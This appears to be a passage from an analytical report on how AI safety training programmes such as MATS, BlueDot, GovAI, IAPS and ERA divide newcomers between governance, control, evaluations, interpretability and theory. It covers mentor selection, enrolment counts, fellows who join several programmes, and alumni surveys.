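The two governance rows total 37 of 126 offers (29%), and counting each person once leaves between 21 and 26. Governance places therefore number at most 26 (21%), because some people with these offers will have joined other streams, such as control.

The ceiling assumes that everyone who joined a governance stream had ticked a governance track. A few people may not have, because the notes to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) suggest that applicants could choose streams outside their original tracks at the last stage.

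The offer figures alone do not rule out that governance streams took nobody, though that would be absurd. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had ticked Empirical and 19 had not. All 19 could have ticked Theory, and the governance applicants could all have gone to Empirical streams.

Governance made up a larger share of interest among MATS applicants than of places. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) reports that 584 people, or 27% of all applicants, ticked at least one governance track. About 4% of them received an offer of any kind, compared with more than 6% of those who ticked none. Using 27% as governance's share of MATS would overstate it by at least a quarter, and perhaps by much more.

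The analysis has no fellow counts for control, evaluations or interpretability. Of the 34 streams open to Empirical applicants, 13 worked on control, 11 on evaluations (possibly only 8) and 8 on interpretability. The numbers of applicants they ranked were in roughly the same proportions, at 59 for control, 60 for evaluations and 41 for interpretability. A person could appear in more than one of these totals.

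Evaluations would have had between 20% and 27% of the cohort's places, assuming that the streams were equally large and that Empirical streams took 85% of all offers, the share that went to people who ticked Empirical. That estimate is probably a little high, because the 34 streams leave out an interpretability stream with its own selection process.

Applicant numbers are a limited measure of interest in these streams because people could apply to as many as they liked. Of the 804 people who reached the last stage, 699 applied to at least one evaluation stream, 627 to a control stream and 604 to an interpretability stream. Most applied for all three kinds of work.

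The analysis also includes the number of completed applications for five rounds: 1,184 for Summer 2024, 878 for Winter 2024-25, 1,454 for Summer 2025, 1,296 for Winter 2025-26 and 2,210 for Summer 2026. MATS had about seven applicants per place in Winter 2023-24 and more than 17 per offer in Summer 2026. The number of applicants rose fivefold over that period, so the number who wanted governance work probably rose too, even if their share fell.

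### The series without the analysis

Without the unofficial analysis, the latest data on fellows is from Summer 2025, when governance was at 9%. The best official evidence after that is MATS's list of streams for Winter 2027, though it covers mentors rather than fellows, and that round has not begun. Of about 62 distinct streams, 16 (26%) are under Policy and Governance, Strategy and Forecasting, or both. Twelve of the 16 are under Policy and Governance. The equivalent figure for the two tracks in Winter 2024-25 was 16%.

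That rise in supply would increase governance's share of fellows only if governance streams were not much smaller than the rest. They were smaller in Winter 2024-25, and if they are as small again, 26% of streams would mean about 17% of fellows in Winter 2027. This rough projection is close to the Summer 2026 ceiling of 21% and does not depend on the unofficial data.

Six streams on the same list, about 10%, are in Theory, and four of those are also listed under Empirical. MATS (2026) announced the dates and new tracks for Autumn 2026, but the fellows have only just started and no breakdown exists.

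### The shape of the change

The only well-documented rise in governance at MATS took place in about a year. No governance fellows were counted in Winter 2023-24, and eight were counted in Winter 2024-25. Summer 2025 also had eight on the posters, but in a larger cohort, so the share did not rise further. In 2026, at most 26 offers were for governance, so the share could have reached about 20%, but that limit is just as consistent with a share that stayed at 9%, or 11 offers.

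In a cohort of 77, one fellow is 1.3 percentage points, so a governance mentor who takes three fellows instead of one raises the governance share by almost three points. With cohorts this small, the difference between 10% and 9% means nothing, and neither does most of the movement in evaluations. From Winter 2023-24 to Summer 2025, the evaluations share was 18%, 17% (planned), 22% and 19%. It was higher in Summer 2023, at a third of projects, but that figure included demonstrations and allowed projects to be counted more than once. Evaluations were already a large part of MATS when the figures begin, and their share has not risen steadily since.

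The largest changes were in interpretability and in oversight and control, which the common story leaves out. Interpretability fell from 44% of fellows to 23% in the year to Winter 2024-25, and then to 18%. Oversight and control rose from 17% to 31% in the same year, while governance gained ten points. Oversight and control then rose to 34%, having passed interpretability to become the largest group.

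Most of the places that governance and control gained had previously gone to interpretability. Theory can't account for those gains, because agent foundations had 8% of fellows in Winter 2023-24 and governance alone went on to gain more than 8 percentage points. The 13% figure for a year later covers the broader agency category, so it doesn't show that theory grew.

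## How the choice of mentors sets the mix of a MATS cohort

Between Winter 2023-24 and Winter 2024-25, the share of MATS fellows working on interpretability fell from 44% to 23%, and the share working on governance rose from zero to 10%. MATS chooses its mentors first and then admits fellows to work with them, so this shift could have come from a different choice of mentors rather than a change in what applicants wanted to work on.

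### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

For Winter 2023-24, MATS's executive team picked the mentors. Researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, and the team considered how much their research would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of them and what they would do without MATS. It also considered how each mentor's research fitted with the rest, because it wanted to support a variety of research. Rocket and colleagues wrote that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the field, since MATS had about 60 fellows per round and the field had only about 500 technical researchers.

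The team also decided how many fellows each mentor could take. It couldn't afford as many fellows as the mentors wanted, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow would add the most. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor might get a first place before an experienced one got an eighth. Funders had indirect influence, because the size of the cohort depended on MATS's budget, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

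A single mentor's allocation could change the mix of a cohort considerably. Neel Nanda had ten of the 63 fellows that winter. Without his stream, interpretability would have made up about a third of the cohort.

For Winter 2024-25, MATS brought in outside advisers to help choose mentors. It had room for about 80 fellows, but the 87 people who applied to mentor expected to take about 223 in total. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and went ahead with the 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

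The advisers scored mentor applicants from 1 to 10 and could suggest how many fellows each applicant should have. Most advisers concentrated on applicants in their own field, and the median applicant got four reviews. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to diversify the research, partly because it suspected that its panel was biased. In certain neglected fields, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. An applicant who averaged 6 could therefore be accepted or rejected depending on their field. MATS did not say how many of its 38 mentors got in with averages below 7.

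MATS then set the number of places for each mentor based on the advisers' scores and suggestions. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from fellows and its own research managers. It accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field. When some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered, it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list.

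*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, written by an applicant for Summer 2024, describes how mentors ranked the candidates they had interviewed and MATS made offers from the top of each list until it had filled the places. The mentors were most interested in the applicant's earlier work on evaluating AI autonomy and on a benchmark for unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge). They asked much less about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to the mentor's own interests counted for far more than other experience.

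Some mentors built this preference into their entry tests. For Winter 2023-24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who worked on provably safe AI, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. MATS also paid for programming tests for some applicants to streams focused on machine-learning experiments. About 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

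According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, part of the unofficial analysis, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time in Summer 2026, instead of leaving each stream to review its own. It used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard and to suggest streams for the rest. The suggestions were advisory, but they give the programme another way to influence which subject a newcomer ends up in.

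### What happened to each field

Winter 2024-25 is the only round for which the same categories cover mentor applicants, accepted mentors and fellows. The shares in this table are MATS's own figures, and the acceptance rates and averages are calculated from its counts.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight & control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 61% | 24 (31%) | 2.2 |
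| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 57% | 17 (22%) | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 29% | 18 (23%) | 2.6 |
| Governance & strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 8 (10%) | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 10 (13%) | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The track counts leave out one of the 87 mentor applicants.

Interpretability lost the most when MATS chose its mentors, because it had the most mentor applicants of any track and the lowest acceptance rate. At the overall acceptance rate of 44%, it would have had ten or eleven mentors instead of seven and, at 2.6 fellows per mentor, about 27 fellows instead of 18. The seven accepted mentors had the largest streams on average, which made up for some of the loss.

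Oversight and control gained at both steps, and together with evaluations it went from 37% of mentor applicants to 53% of fellows.

Governance's share of fellows fell mainly because its streams were small. If its mentors had each taken the average number of fellows, it would have had 12, or 16% of the cohort. The advisers may have suggested fewer places for governance mentors, or the mentors may have wanted fewer fellows or found fewer applicants they liked. Only the first would be the programme's decision, and MATS's figures don't show which explanation is right.

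The agency track, the closest to alignment theory, had as many mentor applicants and as many accepted mentors as governance. If theory's share was low, a lack of people willing to mentor in the agency track was not the reason.

The figures don't fit well with the idea that advisers favoured their own fields. MATS accepted control applicants at about twice the rate of interpretability applicants, yet six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations, and five on governance, national security or information security. These groups overlap because most advisers named several fields.

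The panel had only one adviser in agent foundations, and nearly every applicant had at least three reviews, so someone who applied to mentor in that subfield would have had at least two reviews from people outside it. That might have lowered their scores, or raised them if outside reviewers were less critical. MATS did not publish scores by field.

MATS at first kept the advisers anonymous, comparing the process to peer review. A commenter objected that outsiders could not check the process from totals by field alone, and MATS later named the ten advisers who agreed to be named. They included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both mentored interpretability fellows at MATS, though MATS did not count advisers' ratings of themselves.

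All ten advisers returned for Summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS added five more. The new advisers included Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, and Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperation between AI systems. The larger panel did not visibly shift the cohort toward their subjects. Of the fellows named on that round's posters, 9% were in governance and 10% in agency.

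### How governance entered

Kidd, then MATS's co-executive director and now its chief executive, has given the fullest account of how MATS looked for governance mentors. In Winter 2022-23, MATS backed two, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, without result. For Summer 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, but only one was interested in mentoring. It tried again for Winter 2023-24 with little success.

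In late 2023, Constellation announced its Astra Fellowship for about 20 people, who would work in Berkeley from January to April 2024, at about the same time as MATS's winter round. When a commenter asked how to choose between the two, Kidd replied that MATS had no governance mentors that winter and that Astra was the obvious choice for people mainly interested in governance, because its advisers included Ngo and Kokotajlo. MATS had backed both researchers a year earlier.

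MATS covered theory better than Astra did. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the announcement complained that nearly all of Constellation's listed advisers seemed to share the approach of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and that agent foundations and formal world-models were missing. The commenter acknowledged that very few people do such research and that they might not be available. MATS had Vanessa Kosoy and Dalrymple as mentors that winter. A newcomer set on governance therefore had a reason to choose Astra, and one set on agent foundations had a reason to choose MATS, so the subjects in each cohort partly reflected which mentors each programme had found.

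After the winter round, Rocket and colleagues announced that MATS would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and increase evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They also wrote that governance was likely to be important for reducing AI risk and would benefit from more mentorship programmes. MATS planned to start with at least two technical governance mentors in Summer 2024, because technical governance suited a technical programme, and to decide from the results whether to continue.

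Within days, the number of confirmed governance mentors had risen to four, or six if Kidd included two who worked mainly on value alignment. MATS had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security for the next two rounds, and seven more had expressed interest. Kidd thought mentors were hard to find partly because GovAI, IAPS, ERA and similar programmes were already using most of them. He also suspected that MATS's association with the Berkeley rationalist community and with alignment, which was in its name, put some people off.

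### The dispute over who decides

Commenters on the retrospective argued about who sets the mix, starting from a survey of 23 fellows taken before the winter round's career fair. The organisations the fellows most wanted to meet were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter addressed as Akash, who works in AI policy, thought most fellows could probably do more good at a government AI safety institute, at the evaluation organisation METR or by starting something new, and asked whether the survey reflected MATS's culture.

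Kidd replied that most fellows worked on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and said this made him biased, agreed that the companies were sensible places for people doing interpretability or oversight. Both attributed the fellows' job preferences to the mix of research in the cohort.

Akash disputed that starting point, arguing that MATS had selected the mentors and the fellows, so the cohort's interests came from the programme and were "not an immutable characteristic of the world". Akash said ERA was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance, and wanted MATS to move closer to that split. Another commenter added that MATS's pool of potential fellows already leaned heavily toward people who would work at the big AI companies, because funders had favoured the kind of research done there.

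Kidd mainly answered that MATS had too few governance mentors. He said money was not holding back the summer plans, and that MATS mostly attracted people already heading for technical careers. He partly agreed with Akash, because he thought MATS's strict selection of fellows for work on a subject might make them want to stay in it. The two disagreed less than it appears from the exchange, since Akash accepted that some people chose their research because they wanted a certain job, while others wanted a job because of their research.

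The applicant data give Kidd some support. In unofficial figures for Summer 2026, 76% of applicants selected the Empirical track and 27% selected at least one governance track. Most applicants want technical work, but they apply after seeing what MATS offers, and someone who only wants to work on regulation may apply to GovAI instead.

By the same figures, the applicants who selected a governance track could have filled every place in the cohort more than four times over, and those who selected Theory more than five times. Many of these people also selected other tracks, and some wouldn't have been strong enough for any place, but MATS still had enough applicants to run a cohort with a very different mix.

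Akash's argument is strongest for interpretability. In the passage announcing the cut, Rocket and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability was still a strong interest among would-be fellows and mentors. MATS then accepted 29% of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor for Winter 2024-25, and the field's share of fellows halved within a year. Evaluations, oversight and control, and governance all gained, as MATS had said they would. MATS's selection is enough to explain the change, though newcomers' preferences might also have moved in the same direction, since MATS staff and applicants read many of the same arguments.

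His argument is weaker for governance before 2024. Kidd was defending his own programme when he described three rounds of failed recruiting, but Ngo and Kokotajlo's move to Astra fits his account. It also shows that some governance mentors were willing to mentor elsewhere, so MATS's difficulty was in attracting them.

By Winter 2024-25, the shortage had eased. MATS accepted fewer than half of the governance researchers who applied to mentor, so from then on the selection of mentors and the small size of their streams also kept the share low. The rejected applicants may have had poor ratings, and MATS accepted agency applicants at the same rate, so the figures are not evidence of a particular bias against governance.

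### What a cohort's share can measure

A cohort's mix reflects the decisions of staff, advisers, funders and mentors at least as much as what newcomers want. MATS's decisions are the better-supported explanation for the fall in interpretability, while the availability of mentors matters more for the arrival of governance.

MATS also adjusts its choice of mentors to what other programmes do, which makes the mix of its cohorts a poor guide to the field. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS might add little for a mentor who already had a good supply of junior researchers from a university or through hiring. Kidd wrote that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors. MATS's governance share would then jump, even though fewer newcomers might be working on governance overall. Likewise, growth at GovAI or ERA could keep MATS's governance share low while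 the field as a whole moved toward governance.

Measuring newcomers' preferences would require counts of applicants by track over several rounds with the same list of tracks, and ideally a record of which offers people turned down. Only the summer 2026 round has a usable count, and MATS replaced its list of tracks in the following round.

The order of events also affects how to date a change in the mix. Kidd gave the intended research shares for Summer 2024 before that round began, when MATS had already picked most of the mentors. So by the time a cohort's figures show a new mix, the decision behind it is several months old, and the fellows may have been interested in the subject for much longer.

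## Enrolment at BlueDot, GovAI and other programmes

Newcomers can enter governance through GovAI or IAPS without appearing in MATS's figures. GovAI's seasonal fellowship grew from 12 places in 2022 to 36 in 2024, and BlueDot grew from about 400 students a year to 3,500. Neither increase can show that newcomers moved from technical work to governance, because GovAI has no technical places and BlueDot doesn't break down its totals by course. ERA takes both technical and governance fellows, so its cohorts could show a shift if there were comparable counts for several rounds.

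### BlueDot's totals

BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. The three yearly figures add up to 4,800, so more than 5,000 people took its courses in 2025 and the part of 2026 that the total covers. In a mid-2024 funding appeal, BlueDot Impact expected to train about 5,000 people in 2025 alone.

BlueDot's figures don't always agree. The funding appeal gives 800 people for 2023, not 900. BlueDot also ran a pilot course on pandemics with 100 people that year, which would explain the difference if only one total includes it, but this is a guess. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, which sets out plans for 2024, reports more than 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022, but the yearly totals reach only 1,300 by the end of 2023, including the pandemics students.

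BlueDot's total also depends on whether it counts people who start a course or people who finish it. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. Counting everyone who started would give a total about 1.5 times the number who attended the eighth session and twice the number who completed a project.

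The courses have also changed length. In 2024 the governance course took about five hours a week for 12 weeks, or 60 hours. BlueDot Impact has since advertised it as a 25-hour course, and BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes one of about 40 hours. Enrolment totals count students from 2024 and 2026 equally, though they may have done very different amounts of work.

### When the governance course began

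BlueDot dates its expansion into governance to 2023. In *Who we are*, it wrote that by the end of that year it had redesigned its alignment course and designed new courses on AI governance and pandemics. It dates one round of the alignment course to February 2023 and the pandemics pilot to October, but gives no month for the governance course.

*AI Governance Course*, from AI Safety Fundamentals (BlueDot's brand for its AI courses), lists the earliest dated rounds. They were planned for April and August 2024, and BlueDot expected to run the course every three to four months after that. The course therefore launched between early 2023 and April 2024, most likely in 2023. The Cambridge reading groups that became BlueDot may have discussed governance earlier, so interest in the subject may predate the course.

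### Why the totals can't show a shift

BlueDot's total covers every subject it teaches. By 2026 its live courses included Frontier AI Governance, Technical AI Safety, a project course for people with coding experience, and Biosecurity. Another course, AGI Strategy, gave a general introduction to the incentives and risks in building artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work).

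If a quarter of the 900 students took governance in 2023, for example, the 2024 total of 3,500 would be consistent with governance's share falling to 20% (700 students) or rising to 40% (1,400).

BlueDot's funding appeal allows a rough guess at the governance course's actual share of students in 2024. Each donation it sought would pay for one 400-student round of a course. Two governance rounds would make 800 students, or 23% of the year's total, and three would make 1,200, or 34%. This guess relies on planned dates and a budgeting figure, and actual rounds may have been much larger or smaller. There is no similar guess for 2023, so the 2024 figures can't show a trend. The alignment course also ran at least twice in 2024, in March and June, and nothing in the calendar suggests that governance had overtaken it.

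Enrolment figures split by course would help, but they wouldn't settle the question. BlueDot has recommended AGI Strategy as the starting point for its other courses, so a future regulator and a future interpretability researcher could both begin there. If both then took a second course, those two people would account for four enrolments. The best places to look for a split are the appendix on student numbers in the mid-2024 appeal and the 2023 impact report, whose summary is dated 19 March 2024 on BlueDot Impact's *Blog*.

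The number of governance students who came from technical work would be better evidence. In 2024 BlueDot invited applicants with a technical background who hoped to contribute to governance, and its current course is aimed at engineers and researchers as well as lawyers, economists and officials. If BlueDot published how many students came from each group over several years, the figures could show people moving from technical work into governance, which enrolment totals cannot show.

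### GovAI's cohorts

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists 12 seasonal fellows for calendar year 2022 and 24 for 2023, with 37 expected for 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a final figure of 36 for 2024. Early in 2025, GovAI planned for more than 60 fellows that year, an increase of nearly 70%. The outcome can be checked in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

GovAI ran winter and summer rounds in both 2023 and 2024, so the average round grew from about 12 fellows to about 18. After each round, GovAI publishes a post about the fellows' projects, such as *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) and *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024). A count by round and topic would have to start from those posts.

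Such a count would be useful because GovAI's governance work is broad. In 2024 its researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on a safety-case template for showing that a model is not good enough at cyberattacks to be dangerous. That argument rests largely on evaluations. In *Summer Fellowship 2025*, GovAI said it was particularly interested in hosting more researchers with strong technical backgrounds. Some fellows may therefore have done evaluation work that GovAI counts as governance. If so, GovAI's growth adds to both governance and evaluation, the two categories that newcomers are supposed to be moving into.

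Applications to GovAI rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, and the number of applicants per place rose from 28 to 269. GovAI attributed the increase to growing interest in the field and noted that more of the applicants were mid- to late-career professionals.

MATS's applications grew much less over about the same period. It had 890 applicants for Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24 combined, and about 2,060 for the next two rounds (according to the unofficial analysis). That is a 2.3-fold rise, compared with more than 14-fold at GovAI. This is some of the best public evidence that interest in governance grew faster than interest in technical safety work. Still, a 14-fold rise in one year is too steep to be explained by interest alone. Wider advertising or an easier application form could also have raised the number, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributed. Many people may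 have applied to both programmes.

### Washington and the Applied Track

GovAI's first fellowship in Washington, DC began in September 2025. *DC Fellowship 2025/26* offered applicants two periods, 15 September to 5 December 2025 and 19 January to 10 April 2026. *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* shows that the autumn round went ahead. GovAI then advertised a summer round in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, and applications are open for another in June 2027.

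According to a GovAI job description, there are two Washington rounds a year with about 20 fellows each. That would make about 40 places a year, more than GovAI's whole fellowship had in 2024. GovAI expanded after deciding to spend more time with US policymakers, having spent comparatively little with them in 2024. Thousands of people were already applying for a few dozen places, so funding, supervisors and office space limited the number of fellows more than a lack of interest did. The same was true at MATS once it had found enough governance mentors.

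GovAI's Applied Track is for work other than research. GovAI's call for summer 2025 described a single fellowship in which everyone did research. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, which ran from 8 June to 28 August 2026, invited people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising and similar work. GovAI also mentioned earlier applied projects in the 2026 call, so some fellows had done this kind of work before GovAI advertised a track for it.

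One of those earlier projects was a communications strategy for a new AI safety organisation. If the organisation does technical research, there seems little reason to count its communications strategy as governance work. GovAI counts every place as governance, which was reasonable when all the fellows wrote about policy but is becoming less accurate. In summer 2027, the track's fellows will work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners, which have included the UK AI Security Institute and several funders.

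Two other GovAI programmes don't belong in the fellowship count. GovAI supported 14 Research Scholars in 2024, but these are year-long posts, so adding up annual figures would count some people twice. It also runs a part-time policy programme, which it first tried in early 2023. The autumn 2026 version takes about five hours a week, which makes it closer to a BlueDot course than to a fellowship.

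### IAPS

IAPS's fellowship began with 12 fellows in 2024. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people, and *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28. All of these places, like GovAI's, are in governance.

The number of senior fellows rose from five in 2025 to ten in 2026, while the number of other fellows fell from 22 to 18. The 2026 senior fellows include a former principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army, a Marine Corps pilot and a parliamentary leader from Germany. They may be new to AI policy, but they aren't graduates choosing between alignment theory and governance at the start of a career. If people like this account for more of the growth in governance programmes, the field can gain governance fellows without losing future alignment researchers.

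GovAI's 2024 applicants also included more established professionals from adjacent fields. Neither programme publishes a table of fellows' previous occupations, so it isn't possible to say how much of the growth came from these professionals.

### ERA

ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists nine people in technical AI safety, nine in technical governance and twelve in AI governance. The two governance groups make up 70% of the 30 fellows, and AI governance alone makes up 40%.

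That is much higher than governance's share at MATS, but it may not be an increase. In the 2024 dispute over MATS's mix, Akash put governance at two-thirds of ERA's places, which would be 20 of 30 fellows, one fewer than in 2025. He was describing another organisation's plans in a comment, so this is much weaker evidence than a list of names. If the figure is roughly right, ERA was mostly a governance programme in both years.

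The headings also put some evaluation work under governance. Going by the project titles, three of the nine technical governance fellows were working on clear governance topics, namely chips, monitoring through transparency reports, and emergency responses to AI risks. Another two were testing models, one by building a benchmark for violations of US fair housing law and the other by evaluating models for influence operations. A sixth was building a "model organism" of self-preservation, a model deliberately given that trait so that researchers can study it. The other three projects could count as either governance or evaluation.

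The technical safety list has the opposite problem. One of its fellows was working on safety frameworks for future AI firms, which sounds like governance, and another was assessing how language models manipulate people, which is an evaluation. Sorted by what their projects would produce, 16 to 19 of the 30 fellows (53% to 63%) were working on governance and at least three on evaluations. None of the project titles is clearly alignment theory. Titles can mislead, so these counts are less certain than counts based on ERA's own headings.

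Counting projects instead of fellows would raise governance's share from 70% to 75%, because two pairs of technical fellows each worked on a joint project, while all the governance fellows worked alone.

ERA's total of more than 200 fellows is harder to use. It covers "various programmes", and some of the early fellows may not have worked on AI. *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, names Oscar Delaney as a fellow of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative that summer. He worked on biosecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA. ERA now lists an Oscar Delaney among its alumni and includes fellows from 2022 among its testimonials, so its total probably counts that summer's fellows. If ERA later dropped biosecurity and other subjects to concentrate on AI, governance would have become a larger part of its intake even if the balance between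 governance and technical AI safety had stayed the same.

### The counts together

The table counts every GovAI and IAPS place as governance because both define themselves as governance programmes. The ERA percentages use ERA's own headings.

| Programme | Year | Places or students | Governance places | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 2022 | 400 | Not given | BlueDot Impact |
| BlueDot | 2023 | 900, or 800 | Not given | BlueDot Impact; BlueDot Impact, funding appeal |
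| BlueDot | 2024 | 3,500 | Not given | BlueDot Impact |
| BlueDot | 2025 | About 5,000 expected | Not given | BlueDot Impact, funding appeal |
| BlueDot | All years to 2026 | Over 10,000 | Not given | BlueDot Impact |
| GovAI | 2022 | 12 | 12 | GovAI, report for 2023 |
| GovAI | 2023 | 24 | 24 | GovAI, report for 2023 |
| GovAI | 2024 | 36 | 36 | GovAI, report for 2024 |
| GovAI | 2025 | More than 60 planned | All | GovAI, report for 2024 |
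| IAPS | 2024 | 12 | 12 | IAPS |
| IAPS | 2025 | 27 | 27 | Names listed by IAPS |
| IAPS | 2026 | 28 | 28 | Names listed by IAPS |
| ERA | Summer 2025 | 30 | 21 (70%), of which 9 technical | Names listed by ERA |
| ERA | All years | More than 200 | Not given | ERA |

The table has no governance figures for BlueDot. GovAI's 2025 row gives planned figures, and there is no full-year figure for GovAI in 2026. ERA has a count by area only for summer 2025, so its two-thirds figure for 2024 remains a second-hand estimate. Constellation's Astra Fellowship and SPAR, another research programme, would belong in the table only if they had dated counts by area.

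GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024, more than four times the eight governance fellows in MATS's Winter 2024-25 round. IAPS's first round was also larger than that MATS group. GovAI and IAPS together had 12 governance places in 2022 and 48 in 2024. Most of the growth in governance training therefore took place outside MATS, at programmes that would have added governance places whatever MATS did. The effect on the governance share across all programmes also depends on how fast the technical programmes grew.

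### People who pass through several programmes

The table counts places, so adding programmes together can count one person twice. Calvin Duff, a 2026 IAPS senior fellow, had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and had just completed a winter fellowship at GovAI. Adding GovAI's places to those of IAPS would count him as two newcomers to governance.

Of the 2025 IAPS fellows, Dave Banerjee and Hamish Low were also GovAI summer fellows that year, Lara Thurnherr had been a GovAI visiting fellow, and Brendan Halstead was a MATS scholar. One of the twelve 2024 IAPS fellows, Jamie Bernardi, had been a GovAI seasonal fellow and was a co-founder of BlueDot. Three fellows on the 2026 list, Duff, Severin Field and Kristina Kempkey, had been at MATS.

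Across the three rounds, at least eight of the 67 IAPS fellows (12%) also had a fellowship at GovAI or MATS. The figure is probably higher, since the biographies are short and fellows choose what to mention. ERA's summer 2025 cohort included Oskar Galeev, a former GovAI winter fellow, and two former SPAR participants. One of ERA's testimonials comes from someone who was a fellow in both 2022 and 2024, so even a single programme's total may count a person twice.

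Overlap with BlueDot is probably much greater, but nobody outside BlueDot can measure it. In 2024 BlueDot was sharing information about its students with partners including GovAI and Constellation to help them find candidates for open roles. Even if all 36 GovAI fellows that year had taken a BlueDot course, they would have been only about 1% of BlueDot's 3,500 students. Removing them would barely change BlueDot's total but would leave GovAI with no newcomers of its own. For the smaller programmes, the order in which people joined therefore matters more than the size of the overlap. A fellow who took a BlueDot course first may have chosen governance there, a year or more before appearing in GovAI's count.

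Repeat fellows can also distort the governance share if governance newcomers tend to do more fellowships than technical newcomers. Duff, for example, went from GovAI to IAPS, but technical newcomers also join several programmes. Lily Li, a technical fellow at ERA, had already taken part in SPAR and in ARENA, a short training programme in machine learning for alignment. IAPS and ERA publish their fellows' names, and MATS has published many of its own, so repeat fellows could be identified by matching names across those lists. A complete match isn't possible for BlueDot because its alumni directory is opt-in.

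Some people who took part in several programmes changed subject. Before his GovAI fellowship on compute governance, Banerjee studied at ARENA whether language models that see themselves as superintelligent behave in misaligned ways. Field wrote his master's thesis on interpretability, and his IAPS biography lists AI security and export controls as policy interests. Others continued similar work. Halstead's MATS project with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was already meant to inform compute governance and international coordination, and Kempkey's research at MATS and elsewhere was on national security.

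The IAPS lists also cannot show how many people moved in the opposite direction, because they include only people who joined a policy fellowship. A lawyer who left governance for interpretability would not be on them. Measuring the net flow would require the same kind of biographies from the technical programmes, giving each person's earlier and new subjects.

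## Where alumni went to work

MATS and BlueDot have published several figures for how many of their alumni work in AI safety, but none gives the number working in governance or evaluations. IAPS and ERA name individual alumni and their employers, so these can be counted by hand, but only for 12 and 27 people respectively. Most of the figures also describe people the programmes admitted one to three years earlier.

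### MATS's survey of 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. It got 72 responses, a rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Summer 2023 had 60 fellows, so nearly 100 came from the three earlier rounds. The survey could be very useful because those earlier rounds have no breakdown by subject, and theory was probably at its strongest in them.

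Alumni described their current work by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Of the 72 alumni, 35 (49%) worked or interned on alignment or control, 21 (29%) did alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) worked or interned on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

None of those three answers mentions governance or evaluations. Someone testing models for dangerous capabilities would probably have chosen alignment or control as the closest answer. Thomas Larsen, who took part in one of the surveyed rounds, left alignment research to found an advocacy organisation, which doesn't fit any of the three. At least 15 respondents chose none of them, and some of those may have worked in governance. The total in governance could be higher than 15, because some governance researchers may have interpreted "alignment/control" loosely and ticked it.

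The capabilities figure depends heavily on which alumni are counted. In his LessWrong comments, collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd explained that MATS had first reported it as 7%, or five people. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the programme before Winter 2023-24. Two more had answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed its data. That left one person in 72. Including the two late answers would have made it three in 74, or 4.1%, but Kidd thought this would misrepresent the group because other alumni had answered late too.

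Kidd added that alumni on the safety teams of the companies training the largest models generally ticked alignment or control, and some also ticked capabilities. The answers therefore reflect how people see their own work, and one job could count twice. He also said that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public.

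### The survey of the third quarter of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. In the unofficial analysis of May 2026, MATS tabulated 106 of them by the respondent's latest round. It left out the other 17 because the analysis covered only rounds with application data, which begin with Summer 2023. This excluded the early alumni who were most likely to have started in theoretical research.

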